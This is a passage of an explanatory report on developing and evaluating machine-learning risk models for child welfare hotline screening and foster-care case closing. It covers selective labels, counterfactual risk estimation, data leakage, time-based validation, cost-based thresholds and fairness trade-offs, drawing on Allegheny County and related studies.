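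The links with injury were weaker for Black children. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, a summary by the developers' research group, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, takes this to mean that the system may be underprotecting White children. It could also mean that a high score is a weaker sign of danger for a Black child, because more of the score comes from past reporting and agency contact.

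A New Zealand study, *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, made a similar check on a model with a different label. It trained the model on children born in 2010 to predict substantiated maltreatment, then scored children born in 2011. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP, 2018), the scores of 60,006 infants identified those most likely to be hospitalized or die by age three. The study scored a whole population at birth, so the result may not hold among children already reported. Still, it adds to the evidence that labels created by an agency can carry information about physical harm.

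### The outcome nobody sees

A second problem, even with a better proxy, is that the agency's decision affects the label. Suppose staff screen out a report and another one arrives two months later. An investigation might have prevented the second report or made no difference, and the agency can't go back and investigate to find out.

Statisticians handle this by giving each report two possible outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen if staff screened the report in, and Y(0) is what would happen if they screened it out. If D is the decision, with 1 for screened in and 0 for screened out, the recorded outcome is

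Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

One of the two terms is always zero, so the database holds only Y(1) for screened-in reports and only Y(0) for screened-out ones. This is the selective labels problem. It is extreme for substantiation, because screened-out reports are not investigated and so have no finding to record.

An example shows how much damage this can do. Groups A and B each have 1,000 reports and the same risk. In both groups, 30 percent of families would have another report within six months if staff screened them out, but 10 percent would if staff screened them in, because the investigation leads to help. Investigators would substantiate 20 percent of the reports in each group. The only difference is that staff screen in 20 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, choosing at random within each group.

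| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 200 | 700 |
| Screened out | 800 | 300 |
| Another report after a screen-out (30%) | 240 | 90 |
| Another report after a screen-in (10%) | 20 | 70 |
| Another report, as a share of the group | 26% | 16% |
| Substantiated (20% of those screened in) | 40 | 140 |
| Substantiated, as a share of the group | 4% | 14% |

A model trained on further reports would rate group A as riskier, at 26 percent against 16 percent for group B. If the agency followed it, staff would screen out more of group B and remove the investigations that had kept that group's rate of further reports low. A model trained on substantiation, with every uninvestigated report coded as 0, would make the opposite error and rate group B three and a half times as risky as group A. More data would make both models' estimates more precise but wouldn't correct either error.

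An easy remedy in this example is to analyze screened-out and screened-in reports separately. Among screened-out reports, 30 percent of each group have another report (240 of 800 and 90 of 300), which is the correct value for Y(0). Among screened-in reports, investigators substantiate 20 percent of each group. Version 2 of the Allegheny tool uses a similar restriction, learning only from screened-in reports. But the remedy works here because staff chose at random within each group, which real screeners try to avoid.

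### Estimating risk under a screen-out

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, developed this remedy for realistic data and tried it on calls to Allegheny's hotline. They argue that the relevant quantity is Y(0), since the point of screening is to find the children who would be in most danger if nobody came. (An agency could instead look for the families whom an investigation would help most. That depends on the gap between Y(0) and Y(1), and the two rankings can differ.)

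Their model learns from screened-out reports and then scores every report. With X standing for the predictors, the method treats the average of Y(0) among all reports with predictors X as equal to the average recorded outcome among the screened-out reports with the same X. That step depends on three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision staff made, and a decision about one family doesn't affect another's outcome. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable, and they gave all children in a family the same decision.
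- **Exchangeability.** Among reports with the same predictors, the ones staff screened in would have done no better or worse after a screen-out than the ones staff did screen out. The records must therefore contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.
- **Positivity.** Every type of report had some chance of a screen-out. If staff always screen in a certain type, nobody knows what would happen otherwise. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving such reports out, on the grounds that staff don't need a score for a decision they always make the same way.

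Exchangeability is the weakest of the three assumptions, and no test on the records can confirm it. In group B, for example, staff might hear something in callers' voices that never reaches the database. The 700 reports they screen in might then have had a 36 percent chance of another report if screened out, while the 300 they do screen out have a 16 percent chance. The average would still be 30 percent, but a model trained on the screened-out reports would predict 16 percent. The Allegheny data included the type of allegation and the workers' ratings of risk and danger, which cover only part of what callers said.

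Testing the model raises the same difficulty as training it, because most of the outcomes that would show whether it is right are missing. Coston and colleagues used a technique called doubly robust estimation. It starts with a predicted Y(0) for every report, then uses the screened-out reports to correct the predictions:

estimated average of Y(0) = average of [ m(X) + (1 − D) × (Y − m(X)) / (1 − e(X)) ]

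Here m(X) is the predicted chance of the event after a screen-out, and e(X) is the estimated chance that staff screen the report in. Dividing by 1 − e(X) gives extra weight to screened-out reports of a type that staff usually screen in, since each represents several similar reports that were screened in.

Suppose m(X) is wrongly 20 percent for everyone in the original version of group B. The model then predicts 60 further reports among the 300 screened-out reports, but 90 occur, a shortfall of 30. Staff screen out 30 percent of the group, so the method divides the shortfall by 0.3 to get 100, or 10 percentage points across 1,000 reports. Adding that to 20 percent gives the correct answer of 30 percent. The technique is called doubly robust because the estimate is right if either m(X) or e(X) is right. It does not correct for information missing from the records.

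Coston and colleagues compared their model with a standard one trained on all calls, whether screened in or out. They used more than 30,000 calls with over 1,000 predictors each, and the outcome to predict was another report within six months. The standard model looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equal on screened-out calls alone. When tested with the doubly robust method, their model ranked calls better and its predicted probabilities were closer to the estimated frequencies, while the standard model underestimated the risk. An agency that tested the models against recorded outcomes, as is usual, would therefore have chosen the worse one.

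Nobody knows the true Y(0) for these families, so the researchers also looked at what later happened to the screened-in children. If the agency had screened in the half of calls with the highest scores, the standard model would have included just over half of the children whom the agency later placed outside the home, and the new model would have included 73 percent. In pairs of one child who was later placed and one who wasn't, the standard model gave the placed child the higher score only 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The new model did so 62 percent of the time, which is better but not impressive.

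The check on placements assumes that staff were mostly right about which children to remove, and the doubly robust comparison relies on exchangeability, as the training does. The doubly robust results came closest to the truth on simulated data, where both outcomes were known, but the simulation was designed to satisfy the assumptions. The evidence against pooling all the calls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of Y(0). The label was also another report, a target Allegheny had abandoned, so the method addresses selective labels but does not fix the weak proxy.

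### Learning from decisions on which staff agree

Coston's method requires staff to have decided similar cases differently, but on some types of report they nearly always agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat that agreement as information about risk that the outcome label may not capture.

First, they train a model to predict the screeners' decisions and select the reports for which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95 percent. They then check that the prediction doesn't depend on one or two people. Hotline staff work different shifts and get different calls, so what looks like consensus may be the habit of the one or two people who work Saturday nights. To check this, they calculate how much the prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted for slightly more. If no single worker has much influence, or many workers push the prediction in the same direction,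 they treat the report as one on which staff agree.

For those reports, the developers replace the outcome label with the staff's usual decision, so a report that staff always screen in gets a 1 even if the child was never removed. All other reports keep their recorded outcome. The developers then train an ordinary model on the mixed labels.

They tested this on 46,544 calls that Allegheny received between 2010 and 2014, before the county had a predictive tool. The recorded outcome was the child's removal from home within two years. They held back whether the investigator substantiated the report and whether the family was offered services, to see which models would still identify those cases. The model trained on removal alone tended to miss them. A model trained only on staff decisions identified more of them but was much worse at predicting removal. The model trained on mixed labels identified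 considerably more of the substantiated and served cases than the removal model did, and predicted removal about as well.

This is good evidence that removal misses some of what screeners look for. It is weaker evidence that the screeners are right, because investigators and screeners work for the same agency and may share its assumptions about which families need attention. The researchers were also able to check the results only for screened-in calls, because the other calls had no findings.

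The method's main danger is that people can agree and be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed this by using emergency-room records to simulate the task of picking out patients who needed priority. A model trained on the recorded outcome ranked a random pair of patients correctly about 80 percent of the time. Training on mixed labels raised this to 86 percent when the simulated experts made ordinary mistakes, and still helped a little when half of the experts turned away every woman. When all of them did, the figure fell to 60 percent. An agency can't tell from its records whether staff agree because of knowledge or prejudice, so it has to use other evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't recommend using the method in child welfare without a broader assessment.

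### The missing label at case closing

The gap in the labels is larger at case closing. Re-entry can happen only after a child leaves, but the framework's table has a row for every child in care each month. Suppose an agency has 1,000 children in care on March 1, that 40 leave during the month, and that 8 of the 40 return within a year. The other 960 rows have no outcome. If developers fill them with zeros, the model will assign the lowest risk of re-entry to the children least ready to go home.

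The sensible alternative is to train only on the 40 who left, 20 percent of whom returned to care. A caseworker, and often a judge, thought these children were ready to leave. Applying their outcomes to the other 960 requires the exchangeability assumption again, which is harder to defend here than at the hotline because much of what decides a child's return home may be missing from the database. Positivity is also doubtful, since no judge would return some of these children to their parents. Coston and colleagues' method could in principle estimate the chance of re-entry if the agency closed a case now, but they tested it only on hotline calls.

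Developers also cannot fill the gap by copying a later result backward. If a child goes home in September and stays there, the child's March row still has no known outcome. The parent may have finished drug treatment in July, so a return in March might have failed.

Re-entry is also a proxy, because it is recorded only if somebody notices a new problem after the child goes home. A family with frequent aftercare visits has more people watching than one without. A teenager who leaves care shortly before turning 18 has little time to re-enter, so a label of 0 may reflect only the child's age.

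The most serious omission is cases that stay open too long. The framework's only closing label is re-entry, which can at best identify cases that closed too early. A child who waited an extra year needlessly and then went home permanently is labeled 0, the same as a child who left at the right time. Caseworkers using a model trained on this label can find reasons to wait, but no warning that they have waited too long. If they respond by keeping high-scoring children in care, re-entries will fall and the model will appear successful, even if many of those children could have gone home safely. The agency will also never learn what would have happened if those children had gone home, so the labels for the next version will come from an even more selective group.

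Relying on caseworkers' judgment wouldn't help much. If caseworkers in an agency routinely wait too long, their agreement would count as proof that waiting was right under De-Arteaga and colleagues' method.

To measure late closing, an agency has to collect new data. At each monthly review, the caseworker could record whether a permanent home is ready and, if so, what is holding up the child's exit, such as a court date, missing paperwork or a specific safety concern. The time between the first "yes" and the day the child leaves would be a rough measure of delay. It would depend on caseworkers answering honestly even when the answers might reflect badly on their own work, and the agency would need a few years of reviews to train a model. In the meantime, it could at least report the average delay alongside the re-entry rate, so that people can see whether one is rising as the other falls.

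## Building and comparing candidate models

With the rows and labels in place, developers fill in the predictor columns, train a range of models on older cases and test them on newer ones. The main difficulty is making the test realistic. If information from after the decision gets into the data, a model will do better in testing than it can in real use. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) warns that the gap will probably go unnoticed until an agency deploys the model.

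### Turning records into predictors

Developers can count earlier reports over several time windows, as the framework's example does with foster placement moves. Suppose a report arrives on March 1, 2024, and the agency received earlier reports about the same child on January 20, 2024, on May 4, 2023 and in 2019. The child has one earlier report in the past 90 days, two in the past 365 and three overall, and the latest came 41 days before the new one. These four predictors show that the reports are becoming more frequent, which can't be seen from the total alone.

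Version 2 of the Allegheny tool counts child welfare events over the past 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, and months in the county jail over the past one to three years. It counts these separately for the child, the other children on the report, the parents and the alleged perpetrator. It also has a predictor for each type of allegation, such as substance abuse by a caregiver. Version 1 did not use the caller's allegations, although screeners relied heavily on them. Allegheny County DHS started with 451 predictors for Version 2, and the final model used 126 of them.

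For case closing, Chor and colleagues suggest using demographic, clinical and placement records from the child's current and earlier stays in care. They advise developers to start with a broad set of predictors, because machine-learning methods handle many overlapping predictors well. But each extra source has to keep recording the same thing in the same way. If a source changes, a field that did well in a historical test might be useless in a live tool. Allegheny dropped public benefits data and most of its behavioral health fields from version 2 because the source systems had changed, and nobody could match the old diagnosis categories to the new ones.

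Developers also have to decide how to handle missing values. Kumar, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *A Machine Learning System for Retaining Patients in HIV Care*, replaced a missing birth date with the average age and added a column to mark that the value had been filled in. The extra column can be informative because a missing age for the father, for example, may mean that nobody has identified him.

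### How leakage happens

These markers for missing data can also cause leakage. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Allegheny County, where a model picks the 100 tenants facing eviction who are most likely to use homelessness services within a year. Early on, one of the strongest predictors was whether the developers had needed to estimate a tenant's age. The database overwrote the age field, so if a tenant later used a program that recorded ages, the new value also filled the blank in the older data. A known age was therefore partly a sign that the tenant had gone on to use social services.

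The same thing could easily happen at the hotline. An investigator who visits a family may enter the father's date of birth, and if the database adds it to the original report, a complete record becomes a sign that an investigation took place. A model trained on all reports to predict removal would learn to associate complete records with removal, since removals usually follow investigations. That signal is missing when a new call comes in, because nobody has investigated yet.

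To prevent this, developers need to know when the agency learned each fact as well as when the event happened. If a child was injured on February 10 but the hospital record reached the agency on March 15, developers have to leave the injury out of the data for a March 1 prediction. Vajiac and colleagues tabulated these dates for every data source. For an eviction case, they treated the landlord's claim as known from the filing date and the winner as known only from the hearing date. For fields that staff overwrite, the agency can start saving dated copies now for use in a later version of the model.

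Dates may still be too coarse for a hotline. DSSG's *Cohort and Label Deep Dive* documents Triage, an open-source toolkit for building this kind of model, which works in whole days and includes only what was known before midnight at the start of the prediction date. For a call at 3 p.m., that rule would exclude the caller's own account. Moving the cutoff to the following midnight would include the account but also anything an investigator entered that evening, so a hotline model needs records with the time of each entry.

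Leakage can also come from the way developers divide the data. For version 1 of the Allegheny tool, no child appeared in both the training and test sets, but siblings could be split between the two. Siblings often share a history and an outcome, so some of the test answers were effectively in the training data. The county later acknowledged that this had inflated the tool's published accuracy. In version 2, the developers kept all the children on a report together.

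The surest check for leakage is to predict events that haven't happened yet. Vajiac and colleagues produced a list of 100 tenants in September 2022 without giving it to the staff who allocated assistance. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, close to the 20 percent expected from tests on older data. If leakage had inflated the results of those tests, the new figure would probably have been clearly lower.

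### Testing on later cases

Developers often test a model with k-fold cross-validation. They split the records at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) points out that this lets a model learn from cases that came after the ones it has to predict. For example, a model might predict 2022 outcomes with the help of 2023 records, an advantage it would not have in live use.

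Time-based validation trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones. The training cases have to end one full label period before the test date, so that their outcomes are known by then. That period is three months for the framework's hotline labels and a year for re-entry. The table shows one hotline test and one re-entry test, both with predictions starting on July 1, 2024.

| | Hotline screening | Case closing |
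|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Substantiation within three months of the report | Re-entry within a year of leaving care |
| Newest training cases | Reports received by March 31, 2024 | Children who left care by June 30, 2023 |
| Test cases | Reports received July 1–7, 2024 | Children in care on July 1, 2024 who left during July |
| Test outcomes complete | October 7, 2024 | July 31, 2025 |
| Next test starts | One week later | One month later |

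Suppose developers ignored the gap and trained the hotline model on every report up to June 30. The label for a report from June 20 depends on what investigators found by September 20. If a child's death in August made investigators more cautious, the model would learn from that change before it happened. If developers instead used only the outcomes known by July 1, nearly all the most recent cases would be labeled 0, because a child who left care on June 25, for example, would have had less than a week to re-enter. The model would then learn that recent exits are safe.

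The training and test dates are easy to get wrong. In an example from Chor and colleagues, the label covers six months, but the training cases run to January 1, 2019 and the test takes place on June 1, only five months later. The test date should be July 1, so that the last training cases have a full six months of outcomes.

The gap between training and test cases matters more for case closing. In December 2026, the latest month of exits with complete outcomes is November 2025, and models tested on that month can train only on exits through October 2024. If the agency changed its rules in early 2025 for sending children home, none of those models will have trained on cases decided under the new rules.

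Developers repeat the test at many dates. In an appendix, Chor and colleagues suggest testing weekly for the hotline and monthly for closing, to match how often the agency would use or update the model. But consecutive tests share almost all their training data, so the extra computing may add little. For their monthly foster placement example, they recommend starting with one test every three months.

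The Triage toolkit can build these training and test sets automatically, and it has an option to count a case with no label as a 0. That option makes sense for an event that would always appear in the records, such as a jail booking, but not for substantiation or re-entry.

### The candidate models

No one can tell in advance which method will work best on an agency's data, so Chor and colleagues recommend trying many.

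The simplest candidate is a rule that staff could apply without a model. At the hotline, it might rank families by the number of reports in the past year. At closing, it might rank children by how many times they have returned to care. Comparing the more complicated methods with this baseline shows how much they improve on it.

Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With hundreds of overlapping predictors, the weights can become erratic. A variant called LASSO penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer predictors in the model.

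A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the child had a report in the past 90 days and, if so, the next might be whether the child is under one. The estimated risk for a case is the share of training cases at the end of its branch that had the event. A small tree is easy to read, but a slightly different set of training cases can produce a very different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging hundreds of trees, each trained on a random selection of cases and predictors. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

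Each method also has settings, such as the number of trees and the limit on questions in each tree. Vajiac and colleagues tried more than 5,000 combinations of method and settings. The table shows, for the best version of each method, the share of the 100 flagged tenants who later used homelessness services.

| How the 100 tenants were picked | Average precision | Range across test dates |
|---|---|---|
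| At random | 2% | 1–4% |
| Longest wait since an eviction order | 3% | 0–5% |
| Most recent use of homelessness services | 15% | 8–21% |
| Decision tree | 16% | 8–21% |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 18% | 13–23% |
| Random forest | 20% | 14–25% |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 14–29% |

The best models were ten times as precise as random selection, but a rule based on a single date achieved most of that improvement. The models made five more correct picks per hundred than the rule, and the county would have to decide whether that justifies the cost of running one. The random forest, though more flexible, did no better than logistic regression.

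MDRC's *The Value of Predictive Analytics and Machine Learning* reports similar results from two studies of social service programs, in which simple benchmark models predicted almost as well as machine learning. In one, no model had both high precision and high recall, and the team advised the program not to use predictive modeling. Both studies had much less data than is typical in fields where machine learning has done well. A small county with a few dozen foster care exits a year would have similarly limited data.

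When developers compare thousands of candidate models on the same test dates, the top model's score is likely due partly to luck. They can check for this by setting aside the most recent test period, choosing a model on the earlier ones, and then scoring that model once on the period they set aside.

### Why the usual measure can pick the wrong model

Most published comparisons use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random case with the event scores higher than a random case without it, so a model with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing and one with an AUC of 1 ranks them perfectly.

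AUC measures how well a model ranks reports across the whole list, but an agency acts only on those at the top. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports will lead to the event, the agency can investigate 200, and the order is random within each group of scores in the table.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 highest scores | 60 | 50 |
| Events among the next 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Events among the remaining 600 | 30 | 0 |
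| AUC | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Precision at 200 | 30% | 25% |

Model B has a much higher AUC, but the agency would find ten fewer of the children it is looking for if it used B. B does better only on the reports ranked 201 to 400, which the agency doesn't have time to investigate. If the agency could investigate 400 reports, B would be much better, with 100 correct flags compared with 70 for the other model.

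Hotline staff need a fixed threshold, so tests of a hotline model should use one too. Developers set the threshold using earlier reports, apply it to the test week, and record the precision and the number of flags. A model with steady precision could still flag 40 reports one week and 75 the next, which would greatly affect investigators' workload.

### Thresholds based on the cost of errors

An agency's capacity limits how many cases it can act on. To decide how many it should act on, the agency has to compare the harm from each kind of error.

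At the hotline, let p be the chance that a child on the report is in danger. Let C_FP be the cost of investigating a family without need, and C_FN the cost of screening out a child in danger. The expected costs of the two decisions are:

investigate: (1 − p) × C_FP

screen out: p × C_FN

Investigating is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

**investigate when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

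If an agency thinks that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, its threshold for investigating is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If it thinks missing the child is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent. An agency that investigates only when the chance of danger is above 50 percent is implicitly treating the two errors as equally bad.

At closing, let q be the chance of re-entry if the child leaves now. C_early is the cost of sending a child home too soon, and C_late is the cost of keeping a child in care who could have gone home safely. The expected costs are:

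close: q × C_early

keep open: (1 − q) × C_late

The rule is therefore:

**close when q < C_late / (C_late + C_early)**

If closing a case too early is four times as bad as closing it too late, the agency should close when the chance of re-entry is below 20 percent. A high score is a reason to investigate a family at the hotline, or to keep a case open at closing. If a software fault made every score too high, the agency would investigate more families and keep more children in care.

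The hotline rule assumes that an investigation prevents the harm. If investigations prevent only half of it, the benefit is half as large, and a ratio of nine to one gives a threshold of about 18 percent instead of 10. The closing rule assumes that waiting removes the risk. If a child's risk is 25 percent this month and will still be 25 percent next month, the rule keeps the case open month after month without making the child safer. A better rule would compare closing now with closing after a specific step. Suppose three more months would let a parent finish drug treatment and cut the risk from 25 to 15 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if a ten-point drop in risk matters more than three extra months in care.

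The rules also need calibrated probabilities, and a model can rank cases well without producing them. When an event is uncommon, developers often give the cases where it occurred extra weight in training, which raises the predicted probabilities. In Allegheny's trial of gradient boosting, removals counted 4.43 times as much as other cases. The county avoids the problem by converting predictions into 20 bands, each containing 5 percent of the scored children. Staff can then look up how often the event followed in each band. About 55 percent of test reports with a score of 20, the top band, were followed by a removal within two years.

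Chor and colleagues want the hotline threshold to reflect both potential harms and the capacity to investigate, which may conflict. If a threshold based on harms alone would send 450 reports a month to investigation and the county can handle 360, it has to raise the threshold for now. The other 90 reports still deserve an investigation by the county's own judgment of the harms, which is a good reason to hire more investigators.

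### Comparing models over time

A single model rarely performs best on every test date, so the choice of model depends on how developers combine the results. The table shows the precision of three invented models over five test periods, from oldest to newest.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Period 2 | 39% | 31% | 35% |
| Period 3 | 37% | 31% | 34% |
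| Period 4 | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| Period 5 | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| Simple average | **33.6%** | 31.6% | 32.8% |
| Average weighted toward recent periods | 30.8% | **32.1%** | 31.5% |
| Periods within 5 points of the best model | 3 | 2 | **5** |

Model A has the best simple average, although it has been getting worse and is now the weakest. Model B has the best weighted average, which counts the newest period five times as much as the oldest. Model C is never the best but is always close to it. Kumar and colleagues used this last criterion, staying close to the best, to choose a model that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care.

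For the hotline, Chor and colleagues favor high average precision with some weight on stability. For case closing, they suggest giving priority to recent results if discharge rules or resources are likely to change. That is sensible, but a closing model may have too few recent cases. If 40 children leave care in a month and the model flags ten, one child changes the precision by ten percentage points. An agency that size should pool a year of exits before comparing models.

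Even with 100 flagged cases, chance can easily move a precision of 20 percent up or down by four points. The precision of Vajiac and colleagues' random forest ranged from 14 to 25 percent across test dates, which is wider than the gap between most of their methods. They also left out the period when the county paused evictions during the pandemic, because so few people were facing eviction. A hotline agency similarly has to decide whether to leave out data from 2020, when schools closed and teachers stopped seeing children in person.

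Precision isn't the only consideration. Chor and colleagues recommend plotting each model's precision against its fairness, which might be the difference between racial groups in the share of children the model misses. Suppose four models have these results:

| | Precision | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 8 points |
| Model 2 | 29% | 3 points |
| Model 3 | 27% | 5 points |
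| Model 4 | 26% | 2 points |

Model 2 is better than Model 3 on both measures, so the agency can drop Model 3. The other three form a Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means giving up some of the other. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers precision by one point and narrows the difference by five, which many people would accept. Moving from Model 2 to Model 4 lowers precision by three more points and narrows the difference by only one. Developers can draw the plot, but agency leaders, staff and families should have a say in which point to choose. How easy a model is to explain also matters, but nobody has a good way to plot it.

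### Two comparisons from child welfare

Allegheny's comparison of models for version 2 of its tool is the most useful published example for hotline screening. The developers used 32,224 rows of data from screened-in reports to train four models to predict removal, and tested them on another 13,577 rows from screened-in reports. The high-risk flag used the same cutoffs as the hospital check. A report got the low-risk flag if the highest score was 10 or under and all the children were older than 12.

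| | Logistic regression | LASSO | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Reports flagged high-risk | 23.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Precision of the high-risk flag | 35.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| Recall of the high-risk flag | 39.3% | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Reports flagged low-risk | 9.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Removals among reports flagged low-risk | 16.4% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

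The text of the county's appendix gives somewhat lower precision for the high-risk flag than the table does, at about 43 percent for LASSO and 44.8 percent for the random forest. The table's figures are probably the right ones, because they imply the same removal rate for all four models, about 21 percent of reports. At that rate, LASSO's flag was a little more than twice as precise as picking reports at random.

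LASSO, the random forest and gradient boosting were nearly equal at finding high-risk reports. Per 1,000 reports, gradient boosting would flag 24 more than LASSO and catch about eight more removals. The models didn't differ significantly in how well their scores predicted later deaths and near-deaths. The county chose LASSO, partly because a list of weights is much easier to install and debug than hundreds of linked trees, and partly because its results differed least between Black children and other children.

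Choosing LASSO was reasonable for the high-risk flag but less obviously right for the low-risk flag, which recommends screening a report out. Of the reports that LASSO flagged as low-risk, 7.6 percent ended in a removal, compared with 4.4 percent for gradient boosting, although gradient boosting also flagged fewer reports. An agency that mainly wanted to find families it could safely leave alone might have preferred gradient boosting.

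The poor result for plain logistic regression is odd, since LASSO is the same method with a penalty added. Version 1 also used logistic regression and had an AUC of at least 0.77, though the sibling problem inflated that figure. The low score may be due more to how the developers fitted this model than to the method.

The developers divided the reports, which dated from 2010 to 2014, without regard to time, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of the models would do on later reports. They also didn't include a simple rule, such as ranking families by the number of earlier reports, so the table doesn't show how much of the 47.6 percent a screener could have achieved by using that number alone.

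In *Exploring Machine Learning to Support Decision-Making for Placement Stabilization and Preservation*, Chor, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the records of 12,621 young people in the care of one large Midwestern state between January 2017 and January 2020. Each month, their models predicted who would need, within the next six months, a program that helps keep foster placements stable. They tested a random forest, a decision tree, logistic regression with and without a penalty, and a dummy model as a baseline. They retrained and retested them on successive periods and compared precision among the 100 highest scores.

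The random forest did best, with ten times the precision of the baseline. The practical value of that gain depends on how common the need is. If 1 percent of young people need the program in a given period, ten of every 100 the model picks will need it, and if 5 percent do, 50 will. A simple rule can also beat random selection by a wide margin, as it did for rental assistance. The important predictors included age, past placement changes, and emotional and behavioral needs, which caseworkers would probably have named without the model.

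This paper comes closest to testing the framework's approach to modeling, since three of its four authors also wrote the framework. It shows that the procedure works on real foster care records. But it is about placement disruption, so it doesn't show how well a model can predict re-entry or sort hotline reports.

*Predicting youth at high risk of aging out of foster care* describes a California study that comes closer to case closing. The researchers used 28 years of records to predict which children placed in care between the ages of 12 and 14 would leave without a permanent home by 18. Random forests and gradient boosting did best. Agencies badly want to avoid this outcome, and it partly reflects the harm of waiting too long, which a re-entry label misses. But it can take six years to appear, so a properly timed test would require training the model on children who entered care at least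 six years before the test date, under policies that may since have changed.

### Checking the finalists

The comparison usually leaves a handful of models with similar results. Chor and colleagues suggest looking at which cases each one flags. If two models flag nearly the same families, the agency can pick whichever is easier to run. If they are equally precise but flag different families, the choice affects which families are investigated, so the agency needs to understand why the models differ. Staff reviews of the highest-scoring cases can help explain the differences.

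Developers should also look for patterns in the errors. Vajiac and colleagues' random forest found 55 percent of the people who became homeless again, but only 4 percent of those who became homeless for the first time. Its average recall of 22 percent didn't show that it missed almost everyone in the second group, which was about half of the people it was meant to find. A hotline model that depends heavily on earlier reports could similarly miss newborns whose families are unknown to the agency. Calculating recall separately for first-time families would reveal the problem.

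Another check is to see which predictors matter most. A shallow decision tree helps even if nobody plans to deploy it, because a leaking predictor often appears in one of its first splits. For complicated models, developers often use SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which calculates how much each predictor raises or lowers the prediction for a particular case, starting from the average prediction. Because a predictor's contribution can depend on the order in which predictors are added, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

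Suppose a model's average predicted chance is 20 percent, and it predicts 40 percent for an infant with three recent reports. Given only the reports, it would predict 30 percent, and given only that the child is an infant, it would predict 24 percent.

| | Added by the reports | Added by the child's age |
|---|---|---|
| Reports first, then age | 10 points | 10 points |
| Age first, then reports | 16 points | 4 points |
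| Average (SHAP value) | 13 points | 7 points |

The two SHAP values add up to the 20 points between the average and this child's prediction.

Chapin Hall's *New Method for Interpreting a Predictive Analytic Model in Child Welfare* tests SHAP on a random forest that predicted which 12- to 17-year-olds would run away within 90 days of entering care in Illinois. The data covered 8,255 stays and 29 predictors. Age and placement with a sibling had the largest average SHAP values. Being older raised the predicted risk, and living with a sibling lowered it.

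These values are also easy to misread. In the trial, the combination of being under 15 and living with a sibling had a positive "interaction" value. This means that the model's prediction for the combination was higher than the two separate effects would suggest, not that placing a younger child with a sibling makes running away more likely. One possible reason is that a sibling makes less difference to a child who was already unlikely to run away.

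SHAP shows how each predictor contributed to a model's score, but the score itself may be wrong. In the Illinois trial, 92 percent of the young people with a predicted risk of 40 percent or more did run away. That is surprisingly high for a group that includes predictions as low as 40 percent. Either the probabilities were poorly calibrated or the figure includes cases the model had trained on. Explaining each score would not have revealed either problem. SHAP also divides importance among overlapping predictors, so a family's earlier reports can look unimportant if the model counts them over five different time windows. Adding up the SHAP values for related predictors gives a better measure of their combined importance.

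### What case notes add

Much of what staff know about a family is in written notes, which none of these models used. Chor and colleagues' appendix lists unstructured information from the hotline call as a possible predictor.

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant test in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*. They studied 277 families who had left a family preservation program at a Midwestern agency, and tried to predict whether the children would return to their birth parents. One set of models used scores from two standard risk assessments. Another used the caseworkers' notes, which topic modeling had reduced to 19 numbers per family. Topic modeling finds groups of words that tend to occur together and measures how much of each group a text contains.

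The best model using risk assessment scores was right in 86.4 percent of cases, but most of the children went home, and always predicting that outcome would have been exactly as accurate. The scores model identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child didn't go home. The best model using notes was less accurate overall, at 70.2 percent, but identified 35.7 percent of those cases. Combining the notes with the scores brought no improvement.

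These percentages are based on very few families. The published rates imply that the risk assessment model found one of six cases in which the child didn't go home, and the notes model found five of 14. The notes model also wrongly flagged 16 families whose children did go home, so only about a quarter of its warnings were right. The study is too small to establish whether notes predict better than risk assessment scores.

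Prediction was also easier because the researchers combined all the notes from each family's time in the program, including those from the final weeks, when caseworkers were gathering evidence for their recommendation to the court. A caseworker at an earlier monthly review would have had less information. The outcome was whether the child went home, not whether the child later came back into care.

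*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) advises against using casenotes to predict maltreatment at all. Casenotes record the caseworker's side of events, and caseworkers record more about families they watch closely, both good and bad. The researchers also found that a family's risks and strengths shift over the life of a case, so a score from any one moment is incomplete. However, Moon and colleagues cite earlier work by Field and colleagues, who found that adding text to administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of removal.

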